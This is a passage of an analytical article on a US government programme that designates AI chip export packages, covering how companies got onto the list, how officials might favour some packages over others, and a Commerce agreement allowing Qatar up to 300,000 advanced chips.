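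Wiles made the statement when people were asking whether the administration would screen new AI models and end its feud with Anthropic. She was not writing about exports, but the statement covers AI in general, and applications for the export programme were open at the time, so it is reasonable to hold the administration to it on exports too.

The application process mostly supports Wiles. Any eligible company could apply, there was no limit on the number of packages, and companies that failed could try again. Direct competitors such as AMD and Nvidia succeeded. A government that wanted a single champion in AI chips would be unlikely to have designed the programme this way.

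The openness has limits, though. Lutnick has such wide discretion that a company would struggle to prove Commerce had turned it down for a poor reason. A foreign ministry might also take the company's absence from the menu as a bad sign.

The more important choices may come after companies are on the menu. If the hospital group asked a US diplomat which package to buy, the diplomat could share the whole menu or recommend AMD. The April notice lets officials support one designated package over another, and there is no public rule on how they should choose. So Wiles's statement fairly describes how companies got onto the menu, but it may not describe how officials use it.

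### Results so far and the Qatar deal

By early December, nobody had publicly credited a sale, a loan or an export licence to a designated package. This is unsurprising after three weeks, since governments usually take months to buy large computer systems. There could also be an unannounced licence, because US law generally keeps licence applications confidential.

The largest chip deal since the designations is with Qatar, announced by Commerce on 23 November. The department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that US companies operate in Qatar. The agreement requires checks on customers and controls on physical and remote access to the chips.

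The deal does not appear to have involved a designated package. The U.S. Department of Commerce did not mention one, or the export programme, in its announcement. It presented the deal as a successor to Trump's May 2025 economic agreement with Qatar, which came two months before the order that created the programme.

Companies on the list could still benefit. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious suppliers of the chips, and Amazon or Microsoft could run some of the data centres. But Commerce will allow Qatar to buy at most 300,000 chips, and Qatar may buy fewer. The opportunity comes from an agreement between two governments, and companies without a designated package could compete for the same business.
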